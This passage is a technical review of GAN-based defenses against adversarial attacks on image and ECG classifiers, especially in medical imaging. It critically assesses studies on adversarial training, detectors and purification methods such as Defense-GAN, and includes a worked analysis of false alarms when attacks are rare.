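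The generator is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation for a particular image. Suppose a classifier misdiagnoses patient A only if an attacker brightens a certain patch of the X-ray, and patient B only if the attacker darkens it. PGD computes a gradient for each image and can find both errors. A generator that has not learned to distinguish the two images applies the same change to both and finds only one error. Its training minimizes an average loss over all images, so missing patient B raises that loss only slightly if such patients are rare. A classifier trained on the generator's examples would then remain vulnerable to attacks on those patients' images.

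PGD can miss adversarial examples, and a generator sometimes fools a classifier more often. Mądry and colleagues published a digit classifier hardened by adversarial training and invited others to attack it. Its accuracy was 93.66% under PGD and 88.93% under AdvGAN, whose generator was trained with access to the classifier.

Xiao and colleagues suggested using AdvGAN for adversarial training but did not try it. They tested whether examples made against undefended classifiers also fooled classifiers given ordinary adversarial training. AdvGAN had a higher success rate than FGSM and the optimization attack in 14 of 15 comparisons, but its rate never exceeded 29.5%. Ordinary adversarial training therefore stopped most of AdvGAN's examples, at least when the attacker did not know about the defense.

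### Fixed examples and alternating updates

The simplest way to use a generator in adversarial training is to train it once against the undefended classifier, add its output to the training set with the correct labels, and train a new classifier. This takes little compute, but the examples exploit weaknesses of the old classifier, and the new one may have others that the fixed set of examples doesn't cover.

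The alternative is to update the generator and the classifier in turn. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, removed the discriminator that judges realism and gave its role to the classifier itself. A workshop paper, Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023), in *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, writes their objective as

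min over D, max over G: Σ L(D(x), y) + Σ L(D(x + ε · G(x)), y)

D is now the classifier being protected, y is the correct label and L is the classification loss. In each round, the generator perturbs a batch of images, and the classifier adjusts its weights to label both the original and perturbed images correctly. The generator then produces new perturbations for the updated classifier and adjusts its own weights to raise the classifier's loss. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, except that a network generates the perturbations instead of PGD. Wang and Yu claimed robustness against black-box attacks, which is a weaker claim than robustness against an attacker who has the model's weights.

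*Rob-GAN* (Liu and Hsieh, 2018) also updates a generator and a classifier in turn, but its adversarial examples come from PGD. Liu and Hsieh observed that adversarially trained networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones. They measured the size of the loss gradient with respect to the image, which shows how sharply a small pixel change can raise the loss. During training, it settled at a low level on the training images but kept growing on the test images. They therefore added a generator to give the classifier more images on which to learn robustness.

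In each round, PGD perturbs a batch of real images, and the generator produces a batch of new images of specified classes. One of the discriminator's two outputs separates real images from generated ones, and the other gives the class. At the end of training, Liu and Hsieh fine-tuned the class output on real and generated images, both perturbed with PGD.

On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a strong PGD attack from 29.6% with ordinary adversarial training to 36.4%. They also tested 143 classes of larger photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels:

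| Largest pixel change (scale from −1 to 1) | Ordinary adversarial training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| 0.01 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| 0.02 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| 0.03 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, although methods that add robustness usually lower it. Liu and Hsieh used the same classifier architecture in both arms, but Rob-GAN also had to train a generator and fine-tune the classifier. The comparison therefore doesn't show what ordinary adversarial training would have achieved with the same computing time. Both training and testing used PGD attacks, so the gain in robustness might not extend to other kinds of attack.

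### A closer evaluation on CIFAR-10

Zhao, Mahmoud and Alwidian (2023) tested several versions of Wang and Yu's method in *Evaluation of GAN-Based Model for Adversarial Training*, a longer article on the same project. They trained a small convolutional classifier on the standard CIFAR-10 split of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. They used two generators at once to supply perturbations, hoping this would make training more stable. Tanh confined each output to the range from −1 to 1, and multiplying by ε then enforced a strict ℓ∞ budget, which was 16/255 for training.

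The generator's input mattered most. Zhao and colleagues compared four inputs: the image alone, the image with a random latent vector, the sign of the classifier's loss gradient (the direction that FGSM uses), and the image with that sign. Adding a latent vector made little difference to robustness. Against PGD and FGSM, classifiers trained with the two gradient-free generators scored a little over 40% at a budget of 4/255 and between 10% and 20% at 16/255. Classifiers trained with the two generators that received the gradient sign, which amounts to one precomputed step of a conventional attack, did better throughout.

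With a larger generator that received only the gradient's sign, accuracy under 100 steps of PGD was 57.41% at 4/255, 45.6% at 8/255 and 23.71% at 16/255. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered these figures by less than half a percentage point, so 100 steps were probably enough for the test. An undefended classifier scored about 0% under PGD. The defense lowered accuracy on unaltered images by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, from a little above 80%.

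The test attacks differed from the generator used in training, which makes this a fairer test than one that reuses the generator. They were still somewhat related to it, because FGSM and PGD follow the same gradient that the best generators received as input. For ℓ∞ attacks, Zhao and colleagues did not train a comparison model with PGD. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10, close to Zhao and colleagues' result at 8/255, but with a different network, so these results don't show which method is better.

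The generator also appeared to be a weaker attacker than PGD. Zhao and colleagues took a picture of a ship and increased the size of each method's perturbation until the classifier changed its prediction. PGD needed the smallest change and FGSM the largest, with the generator in between. This test used only one image, but a second result also suggests that the generator was weaker. When they extended training from 100 passes through the data to 200 and 300, accuracy under FGSM rose slightly while accuracy under PGD fell. They suspected that the generator had settled on the one-step gradient direction and stopped producing new attacks. Another possibility they raised was that the classifier lost its resistance to old perturbations as it adapted to the generator's new ones.

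For ℓ2 attacks, Zhao and colleagues did train a comparison model with PGD. They trained both this model and the generator-trained classifier with a budget of 64/255, then attacked both with PGD at 128/255. The generator-trained classifier kept about 60% accuracy, and the PGD-trained one about 40%. Another of their tests undermines this evidence for the generator, because it shows that PGD missed most of the damaging perturbations within the budget. At 64/255, PGD left the generator-trained classifier with 68.73% accuracy, while the generator cut its accuracy to 22.00%.

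Zhao and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradient is a poor guide to finding them. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimization to search for a small perturbation but sets no fixed limit on its size, reduced accuracy to 20.58%. Zhao and colleagues did not report how the PGD-trained classifier fared against the generator or Carlini–Wagner, so that classifier's true ranking is unknown. The generator was more useful to a defender here as a second test than as proof that the classifier was robust.

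The savings in computing time are uncertain as well. Zhao and colleagues counted the backward passes, in which gradients flow back through the networks, in each round of training. Their method needs up to five: two to compute gradients for the generator's input, one to update the classifier and one to update each of the two generators. Adversarial training with K steps of PGD needs K + 1, so ten steps would require 11. The generator method therefore needs fewer passes once K exceeds four, but the count doesn't account for how long each pass takes. Based on the layer sizes in the article, each of the smaller generators has about 1.7 million weights, compared with about 1.2 million for the classifier. Zhao and colleagues gave no running times, saying that these depend on model size and the training environment.

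### Attacks on tissue, X-ray and eye images

The best-documented medical experiment, in *Augmenting Histological Images with Adversarial Attacks* (Lockshin, Khvostikov and Krylov, 2022), used a fixed set of examples. The dataset had 22,500 microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, including tumor, normal lining, muscle and fat. The classifier, a widely used image network called ResNet-34, was trained on 18,000 of the images and tested on the other 4,500.

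They enlarged the training set in two stages. First, a GAN called StyleGAN2 generated 18,000 new tissue images, and a second GAN increased their resolution. AdvGAN then produced a perturbed copy of each of the 36,000 images, for a total of 72,000. They trained one classifier on each version of the training set:

| Training set | Unaltered test images | AdvGAN attack | FGSM attack (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
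| 18,000 real images | 95.67% | 55.24% | 68.76% |
| Plus 18,000 generated images | 97.56% | 63.42% | 83.54% |
| Plus 36,000 AdvGAN examples | 98.58% | 97.40% | 90.38% |

The rise from 63.42% to 97.40% shows that a classifier can learn to withstand a particular generator's perturbations, but it is weak evidence that the classifier can withstand other attacks. Lockshin and colleagues describe only one AdvGAN training run, and they tested its output on all three classifiers. An attacker with access to the final classifier could train a new generator against it.

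FGSM was a different attack from the one used in training, but it too targeted the wrong model. Lockshin and colleagues computed the FGSM examples on the classifier trained only on real images, to represent an attacker who did not know about the extra data, so the other two classifiers faced only transferred attacks. About two thirds of the improvement against FGSM appeared before they had added any adversarial examples. The generated tissue images may have helped, but some of this gain could have arisen because the attack was made for another network. Training a second classifier on the same 18,000 images, from different starting weights, would have shown how much of the gain arose this way.

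The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary adversarial training that uses the same amount of computation. All three classifiers trained for the same number of passes through their data, so the last one processed four times as many images as the first. The two image-generating GANs took nearly nine days to train on one graphics processor, and developers could have used that time for PGD training instead. Lockshin and colleagues acknowledge that people can easily see the AdvGAN noise. Their training objective gave misclassification ten times the weight of the penalty on the noise's size, which may have led the generator to make large changes.

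Gopalakrishnan, Joseph and Srikanth (2025), in *Identify Vulnerability of Adversarial Attack on Medical Images*, covered more kinds of image and more attacks. Their main datasets were 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients and 3,662 retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy. They also used a second set of about 4,000 retinal images that also covered cataract and glaucoma, and a set of lung nodules from CT scans. They generated synthetic images with a Wasserstein GAN and applied FGSM, PGD and noise to them. A pretrained network then extracted features from the real and attacked images and passed them to a classifier that suppresses small feature values as likely noise.

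They reported 98.45% accuracy on chest X-rays and 98.73% on the retinal photographs. Replacing the Wasserstein GAN with a standard GAN lowered these figures to 96.25% and 96.49%. They also tested attacks not used in training. On chest X-rays, accuracy was 95.10% under Carlini–Wagner, 93.52% under the Boundary attack (which uses only the model's decisions), and 93.85% under AutoAttack (a standard combination of strong attacks). The retinal results were about one percentage point higher.

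Gopalakrishnan and colleagues describe the task sometimes as identifying attacks and sometimes as classifying medical images, so it is unclear what these figures measure. They would be remarkable if they measured diagnosis under attack, but a model can detect that an X-ray has been altered without being able to diagnose pneumonia from it. The article also does not specify the perturbation budget for the additional attacks or whether they targeted the complete system or only part of it. An attack aimed at a separate diagnostic network, for instance, would not be designed to evade a classifier that detects attacks.

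The comparison between GANs also doesn't isolate the value of using one. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did not train the same classifier on FGSM and PGD versions of the real images alone, which would be ordinary adversarial training. They compared their results with published accuracy figures for other methods, but did not match the amount of computation. Their system still scored well on several unfamiliar attacks, but the study doesn't show that the Wasserstein GAN was the reason or that patients would get the correct diagnosis.

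### Segmentation and simulated scanner noise

Segmentation models assign a label to every pixel, or to every small cube of tissue in a 3D scan. An attack on them can shift the border of an organ or erase part of a blood vessel. Escobar Palomeque (2020), in *Generative adversarial networks for robust medical image analysis*, from the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia, begins with the problem that segmentation models often do poorly on images unlike their training data. Daza, Pérez and Arbeláez (2021), in *Towards Robust General Medical Image Segmentation*, noted that researchers had studied the robustness of 3D diagnosis only for specific tasks and with limited attacks, and proposed a more general framework.

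An image can be unfamiliar to a model without having been attacked. Scanner noise doesn't depend on the model that will read the image, whereas an attacker chooses the change that most harms that model's performance. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on random noise and found that this gave it almost no protection against FGSM, so a model's resistance to scanner noise is not evidence that it can resist an attack.

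A model trained to withstand tiny changes to each pixel may have learned nothing about errors caused by patient movement. If a patient moves and the whole image shifts by one pixel, the values along the edge of a vessel can change by far more than a typical perturbation budget allows.

Dang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring lightweight knowledge distillation with adversarial attack*, combined the two ideas to trace coronary arteries in X-ray images. Their attacker is a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another of the same size. It receives an angiogram and one of four disturbances: Gaussian noise, uniform noise, impulse noise (isolated extreme pixels) or misalignment. It then outputs a visible perturbation. Feedback from the segmentation generator trains the attacker to make the disturbances harder to handle, while a term in the loss keeps them from becoming too severe. The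 disturbances are meant to imitate faulty sensors, transmission errors and patient movement, but unlike a scanner, the attacker also adapts them to the model.

A large teacher network learns from the original and generated images, and a smaller student network learns to imitate it. Dang and colleagues used a public set of 130 angiograms and a hospital set of 7,824 images from 486 patients. They kept each patient's images within one of five groups and tested on each group in turn. Adding the attacker to an otherwise complete system had these effects on the student:

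| Measure | Public set, without → with attacker | Hospital set, without → with attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 97.23% → 98.39% | 96.35% → 97.52% |
| Sensitivity | 87.60% → 90.81% | 87.54% → 88.19% |
| F1 score | 85.95% → 87.47% | 83.72% → 85.61% |

The gains are modest, and some are small compared with the variation between groups. On the hospital set, sensitivity rose by 0.65 percentage points, while its standard deviation without the attacker was 1.25. The article also gives the full system's F1 score on the public set as 87.47% in one table and 88.47% in another, and it prints the formula for precision as the formula for sensitivity. Sensitivity is the share of true vessel pixels that the model finds, and precision is the share of the pixels it marks that are correct, so the difference matters to a doctor worried about missed vessels.

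All these results are for ordinary test images. Dang and colleagues reported no accuracy under FGSM, PGD or even the four disturbances used in training, so the study provides no direct evidence of robustness to attack. They also did not compare their method with ordinary adversarial training. A simpler control, adding the four disturbances at random without a trained attacker, would have shown whether adapting the noise to the model was worth the extra computation.

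Dang and colleagues came closest to testing real differences in imaging when they trained on one dataset and tested on the other. A model trained on the hospital images reached 98.45% accuracy and 87.94% sensitivity on images from that hospital, while a model trained on the public set reached 89.38% and 78.36% on the same hospital's images. The two sets differ in their scanners and in how thoroughly doctors had marked the smaller vessels, so noise accounts for only part of the gap. They did not repeat this test without the attacker, so it is unclear whether the attacker's simulated noise helped the model cope with a different scanner.

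## Experiments with discriminators that detect adversarial examples

A GAN's discriminator is a poor detector of adversarial examples without retraining. It learns to detect its own generator's flaws, such as blurred edges or odd textures, whereas an adversarial X-ray is a real X-ray in which each pixel may be off by only one gray level. As the generator improves, the discriminator loses even that ability, and its ideal output approaches 1/2 for every image. An attacker can also use the discriminator's gradients to run PGD against it.

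### Training a detector against attacks on itself

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to train a discriminator for this job, which they later renamed generative adversarial training (GAT). It uses a separate detector for each class. The classifier first assigns an image to a class k, and the detector hₖ then judges whether the image is a genuine member of that class. Each detector's weights θₖ come from this objective:

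min over θₖ: E[ max over δ within the budget: L(hₖ(u + δ), 0) ] + E[ L(hₖ(x), 1) ]

Here x is an unaltered image from class k and u is an image from any other class. The loss L is small when the detector outputs 1 for x and 0 for the altered image u + δ.

Suppose a hospital wanted to protect a model that labels chest X-rays as healthy or pneumonia. To train the "healthy" detector, PGD would alter each pneumonia X-ray, within the budget, to bring its detector score as close as possible to that of a healthy one. Training would then adjust the detector's weights to score the altered X-rays near 0 and unaltered healthy X-rays near 1, and PGD would start again on the updated detector. Once deployed, the detector would check every X-ray that the diagnostic model labeled "healthy" for a disguised case of pneumonia.

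PGD replaces the generator here and starts from images of another class instead of random numbers. Because the perturbation budget prevents PGD from imitating the target class perfectly, the detector keeps some information about where real images lie, and its output does not drift toward 1/2 everywhere. PGD also attacks the detector regardless of whether the altered image would fool the classifier. This makes training harder than it needs to be, but a detector that withstands every change within the budget also withstands the subset that would fool the classifier.

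Yin and colleagues measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector ranks a random clean image as more genuine than a random attacked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.3, all ten detectors had an AUC above 0.99 under direct PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, AUC ranged from 0.96 for cars down to 0.79 for cats, which means an attacked image outranked a real picture of a cat about one time in five.

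Raising the number of PGD steps from 40 to 500 lowered the AUC of the airplane detector only from 0.923 to 0.920. However, the training attack needed small enough steps. One detector, trained with PGD steps of a full gray level, scored 0.997 against an attack with steps half that size, but only 0.885 against one with steps a tenth that size. Yin and colleagues say their method gives a performance guarantee, but their evidence is that PGD failed to find worse perturbations, which does not prove that none exist. They also selected the CIFAR-10 detectors by their scores on the test images, so they make no claim about how well those detectors generalize.

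Running ten detectors took about ten times as long as running one ordinary classifier. A model that chooses between two diagnoses would need only two detectors. Yin and colleagues tested detectors for digits and small photographs, and a single detector for pictures of dogs, but used no medical data.

### Heartbeats and a generator's near-copies

*ECG-Adv-GAN* (Hossain, Kamran and colleagues, 2021) was the first of these studies to use a retrained discriminator on health data, in this case electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. One output of the discriminator separates real heartbeats from generated ones, and the other assigns each beat to one of four types. The generator receives a real beat, its type and random noise, and produces a near-copy of the beat.

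The team calls these near-copies adversarial examples, although the loss function rewards the generator only for copies that pass as real and stay close to the original, not for causing a wrong diagnosis. The copies still misled other classifiers. The team retrained four published designs on real beats and reported accuracies of only 70% to 87% on copies of beats from the same patients. But the discriminator never received examples from FGSM, PGD or any other standard attack, so its results show only how well it recognizes copies from the generator it trained with.

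The beats came from the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a public collection of 48 ECG recordings from the 1970s. The team tested detection on equal numbers of real and generated beats. When beats from the same patients appeared in both training and test data, the discriminator was right 87.8% of the time. On new patients, its accuracy fell to 77.8%. It still caught 91.2% of the generated beats, but it also flagged 35.5% of the real ones, up from 17.1%. For a patient with a pulse of 70, that would mean about 25 false alarms a minute.

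Hossain and colleagues concluded that generative networks are far superior at detecting adversarial examples. They compared their classifier with other classifiers but tested no other detector. The drop in performance on new patients is the more useful result for a hospital, where nearly every patient is new to the model.

### ECG-ATK-GAN

The same group then trained a discriminator on standard attacks. Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021), in *ECG-ATK-GAN*, gave it three outputs: whether a beat is real or generated, whether it has been attacked, and what type of beat it is. The training objective combines four losses:

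L = L_adv + L_mse + 10 · L_atk + 10 · L_ary

L_adv is the adversarial GAN loss. It pushes the first output toward 1 for recorded beats, attacked or not, and toward −1 for generated ones, while the generator is trained to undo this separation. L_mse is the mean squared difference between the generator's output and the original beat, and it keeps the generated beats realistic. L_atk is the classification loss for the attacked-or-not output, with errors on attacked beats weighted 5% more heavily than errors on clean ones. L_ary is the classification loss for the type of beat. The factors of 10 give the two classification losses much more weight than L_adv.

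The MIT-BIH test set contained 19,327 beats: 17,571 in a broad normal group, 1,126 supraventricular (early beats that start in or near the heart's upper chambers), 473 ventricular and 157 fusion beats, which mix a normal and a ventricular beat. The second dataset, from the German institute PTB, had 10,000 beats from healthy people and 10,000 from patients who had had a heart attack. A fifth of these beats were held back for testing.

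Four of the six attacks use the model's gradients: FGSM, PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random starting point. The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump use only the model's final answer. Both search for a small change that keeps the answer wrong, and HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries. The limit on the perturbation was 0.01 for most attacks and 0.1 for Carlini–Wagner, with each beat scaled from 0 to 1. The article gives no limit for HopSkipJump.

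Hossain and colleagues also trained three competing classifiers on attacked and clean beats. The best was a 2020 network whose designers had used a separate GAN to enlarge its training data. The table gives the reported accuracy in identifying the type of beat or the heart attack.

| Test beats | MIT-BIH, ECG-ATK-GAN | MIT-BIH, best rival | PTB, ECG-ATK-GAN | PTB, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
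| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| FGSM | 98.7% | 92.6% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| BIM | 98.1% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 95.8% |
| PGD | 98.4% | 96.5% | 99.6% | 96.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.8% | 95.4% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Boundary | 93.0% | 90.1% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 71.9% | 70.5% | 71.8% | 70.2% |

ECG-ATK-GAN leads in every row. Its lead on MIT-BIH is 1.9 percentage points under PGD and 1.4 under HopSkipJump, which is small compared with how much both networks gained from training on attacked beats. The two networks also differ throughout, and Hossain and colleagues did not train their discriminator without the generator or without the attacked-or-not output, so the lead could come entirely from its layers rather than the GAN.

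The MIT-BIH figures need a second correction. They closely match an average of four yes-or-no accuracies, one for each type of beat, so they do not appear to be the share of beats classified correctly. On this averaged measure, a model that calls a normal beat ventricular still scores 50% for that beat, because it is right that the beat is neither supraventricular nor fusion. The article also reports sensitivity, the share of each type of beat that the model identified. Combined with the number of test beats of each type, the sensitivities imply that the model classified only about 44% of all beats correctly under HopSkipJump. A program that always answered "normal" would be right for 91% of beats and score about 95% on the averaged measure.

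The same calculation for PGD gives about 96% for ECG-ATK-GAN and 93% for the rival, a wider gap than in the published figures. PTB has two classes of equal size, so its accuracies can be read directly. The 71.8% accuracy there compares with 50% for guessing. Hossain and colleagues attribute the poor results under HopSkipJump to heavy noise with no clear pattern.

High overall accuracy also hides weaker performance on rarer beats. On clean data, ECG-ATK-GAN identified 83.7% of supraventricular beats, while the best competing model identified 93.0%. Out of 1,126 such beats, ECG-ATK-GAN missed about 184 and the other model missed about 79. The other model would be more useful to a cardiologist looking for this arrhythmia unless attacks were common.

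Sensitivity to supraventricular beats rose to 89.0% under PGD and to 91.1% under Carlini–Wagner, although an attack designed to cause errors should not make a model better at finding an arrhythmia. One likely explanation is that the test attacks targeted an earlier version of the model. The team computed the attacks on the discriminator, added the attacked beats to the training set, and then trained the final model. The article does not describe recomputing the test attacks against that final model. The team may also have trained a separate model for each attack, as its description of the PTB training sets suggests. In that case, no single network achieved all the results in a column, and a hospital would have to know which attack was coming to choose the right model.

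The text describes an 80/20 split of beats, with no mention of keeping each patient's beats together. Consecutive beats from one heart look similar, so a model can do well on the test set partly because it was trained on beats from the same patients. In the earlier ECG-Adv-GAN study, for example, detection accuracy dropped by ten points on new patients.

The largest gap is that Hossain and colleagues report no figures for the discriminator's attacked-or-not output, such as how many attacks it caught or how many clean beats it flagged. ECG-ATK-GAN therefore provides evidence about classifying beats after training on attacks, but its discriminator's value as a detector is unknown.

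### Simple detectors on medical images

Attacks on medical images may be easy to detect without a GAN. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019) used the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of skin lesions. PGD reduced accuracy to below 1% on all three with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, whereas attacks on ordinary photographs often need 8/255.

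They then tried four detectors that use the diagnostic network's internal features instead of the pixels. Kernel density measures how closely the features of training images from the same class surround an image's features. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how distances to the nearest neighbors grow. The other two detectors feed features from a late layer into a standard classifier, in one case after rounding them to a few levels. They trained all four on clean and attacked examples. The table gives each detector's lowest AUC, in percent, across FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

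| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Late-layer features | 99.97 | 99.97 | 98.7 |
| Rounded features | 98.9 | 87.6 | 86.5 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 94.2 | 78.4 | 64.8 |

The two best detectors exceeded 98% in every case, while on ordinary photographs such detectors often fall below 80% against some attacks. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's features. A medical image activates a small, simple pattern, usually around the lesion, and an attack shifts the network's attention to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. In a photograph of a cat, an attack may shift attention only from the ear to the face.

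A detector trained on FGSM or PGD alone also recognized the other attacks with an AUC of 100%. This result is weaker than it looks because the test used the same underlying images as training, altered by different attacks, so the detector had already seen the clean images it had to accept. The main results use separate images for testing, though only 107 for skin lesions.

All these attacks were designed to fool the diagnostic network but not the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes that detectors that perform well against such attacks can fail once the attacker also targets their score. Ma and colleagues expected that attacks confined to the diseased region might produce features that look normal.

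For a hospital that already runs a diagnostic network, a small classifier on that network's features takes much less computation than a GAN, so a GAN has to offer something extra. It might, for example, detect attacks without needing attacked examples. *Anomaly detection of adversarial examples using class-conditional generative adversarial networks* trains a GAN on clean images of each class, then uses three statistics from the generator and discriminator to judge whether a new image fits the class that the model predicted. Such a detector does not depend on the developer guessing the attack, although anything unusual about a patient could also make an image fit badly. Another possible gain is a single network that both diagnoses and detects, which Hossain and colleagues aimed to build. Neither of their ECG studies compared the GAN with a detector like kernel density, so they don't show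 that it detects anything a simpler method would miss.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) begins with a discriminator trained to sort images into six classes: clean, FGSM, PGD, adversarial patch, "functional" changes to texture or context, and geometric changes such as rotation. A second stage makes ten altered copies of each image, for example by flipping or blurring it, and measures how much the classifier's answers and internal features vary. A final network uses five such measures to produce a verdict and an estimate of its own uncertainty.

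On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs, the pipeline's AUC was 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD, and 88.3% for geometric changes. It fell to 86.5% on a combination of PGD and geometric changes that was not in the training data. Removing the discriminator lowered the overall AUC from 92.1% to 87.5%, so the discriminator appears to be one of the more valuable parts of the pipeline.

The 4.6-point gain that Boughdiri and colleagues report is hard to interpret from their description. In the published algorithm, the final network receives only the five stability measures, and no later step uses the discriminator's output. They trained the discriminator on labeled attacks with an ordinary classification loss and did not compare it with a plain six-class classifier trained without a generator. The gain may therefore come from training on labeled attacks, which any classifier could do.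 They name medical imaging as a possible use but tested only photographs, and they ran no attack aimed at the detector.

Other work from these years provides little evidence on whether GAN discriminators can detect adversarial medical images. *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (2025) concerns attacks that corrupt a model's training data, rather than attacks that alter a scan. The 2025 system of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used chest X-rays and retinal photographs, but its GAN supplied synthetic images and a separate classifier made the decision.

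*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) reports the clearest recent test on medical images. Its detector adds weak random noise to an incoming image eight times and takes the median change in the model's output. Noise hardly affects the diagnosis of a clean image, but it disrupts a finely tuned perturbation, so the output for an attacked image moves back toward the correct class. The detector flags the image if the change exceeds twice the standard deviation seen on clean images. The method uses no GAN and requires no additional training.

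The researchers tested the method on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three networks and four attacks. On average, it caught 94.8% of attacks and flagged 3.0% of clean images. They excluded attacks that failed to change the diagnosis and images that the model had misread before any attack. They acknowledge that adversarial patches would be harder to catch because weak noise barely disturbs a patch. They also argue that an attacker would struggle to get around the noise, but they report no experiment in which one tried. Despite these limits, the method sets a baseline that a medical GAN detector should have to beat on the same images.

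### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

All these results describe how a detector performs on clean and attacked images separately. A radiologist who receives an alarm needs to know something else, namely how likely it is that this scan has been attacked. The answer depends on how common attacks are:

P(attacked | alarm) = s · p / (s · p + a · (1 − p))

Here p is the share of scans that attackers have altered, s is the detector's sensitivity (the share of attacks it catches), and a is its false-alarm rate on clean scans. Suppose that one scan in 10,000 has been attacked, and that a detector has a sensitivity of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. In a million scans it would give these results:

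| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Clean | 19,998 | 979,902 | 999,900 |
| Total | 20,096 | 979,904 | 1,000,000 |

Only 98 of the 20,096 alarms, or about 0.5%, are correct. A hospital that reads 1,000 scans a day would get about 20 false alarms every day and one real attack every ten days. If half the scans had been attacked, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

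Tests often use such a mixture. The ECG-Adv-GAN study combined equal numbers of real and generated beats. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which tested a detector for models that handle both images and text, used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, with the threshold set for 2% false alarms. The main AEGIS test set had five attacked images for every clean one. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is almost useless from such tests for predicting precision in a clinic where attacks are rare. If one scan in 10,000 had been attacked, only about one in 317 alarms would be correct at the average rates of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector.

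AUC can mislead in the same way. Suppose a detector scores 1% of clean scans as more suspicious than any attacked scan, perhaps because those patients have metal implants, and ranks every other scan correctly. Its AUC is 99%, but it cannot catch any attack without also flagging that 1% of clean scans. If one scan in 10,000 is attacked, at most about 1% of its alarms can be correct. For half of all alarms to be correct at a sensitivity of 98%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one clean scan in 10,000. Measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of clean test images, far more than most of these studies had.

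The figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often attackers alter medical scans. The rate could vary widely between sources. If an insurer suspected one clinic of fraud and a tenth of its images had been altered, about 84% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A detector could therefore be useful in an audit even if it raised too many false alarms for routine screening.

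A second detector could check the alarms of the first. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, about 96 attacks and 400 clean scans out of the million would still be flagged, and roughly one alarm in five would be correct. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because an implant or a rare anatomy that confuses one detector may well confuse another.

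Sending each flagged scan to a radiologist would limit the harm, since the radiologist can diagnose the patient without the model. But a person usually cannot see the perturbation, so the main evidence of an attack would be a diagnosis that differed from the model's, which could also result from an ordinary model error. Radiologists would also spend time on false alarms, which would be more common for patients who differ from those in the training data.

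## Experiments with GANs that reconstruct clean inputs

When a detector flags an X-ray as adversarial, the hospital still has no diagnosis from its model. Purification is meant to make one possible by reconstructing a clean image for the model to classify. Some GAN methods search for the generator output closest to the X-ray, while others train a generator to remove the attack in a single pass.

### Searching for the closest generated image

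Defense-GAN is the best-known search method. Samangouei and colleagues described it in these steps:

1. Train a Wasserstein GAN, with the gradient penalty, on the classifier's clean training images. The GAN does not need their labels.
2. When an image x arrives, draw R random latent vectors.
3. Starting from each one, take L steps of gradient descent on the squared distance ‖G(z) − x‖².
4. Keep the latent vector z* whose output is closest to x.
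5. Give G(z*) to the classifier instead of x.

Each step of the search adjusts the latent vector z and leaves the generator's weights alone:

z(t+1) = z(t) − η · ∇_z ‖G(z(t)) − x‖²

Here η is the step size. The search resembles PGD in reverse, since it lowers a distance where PGD raises a loss.

The search needs several starting points because it can get stuck. Suppose x is a handwritten 7 and the starting vector produces a 1. The search may move in small steps to the 1 that best overlaps the 7 and stop there, because any small change from that point increases the distance. When the search took 100 steps from a single starting point, a classifier correctly labeled only 70.4% of unaltered digits, compared with 99.7% with 20 starting points.

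The number of steps has a less simple effect. Samangouei and colleagues varied it with ten starting points, using FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3 that they had made on a substitute model:

| Steps (L) | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on attacked digits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92.7% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 97.3% | 89.5% |
| 400 | 98.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,600 | 99.6% | 90.8% |

More steps kept improving the reconstruction of clean digits, but with many steps, the reconstructions of attacked digits began to include parts of the attack. The best setting therefore depends on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues acknowledge that L and R may be hard to choose without knowing the attack.

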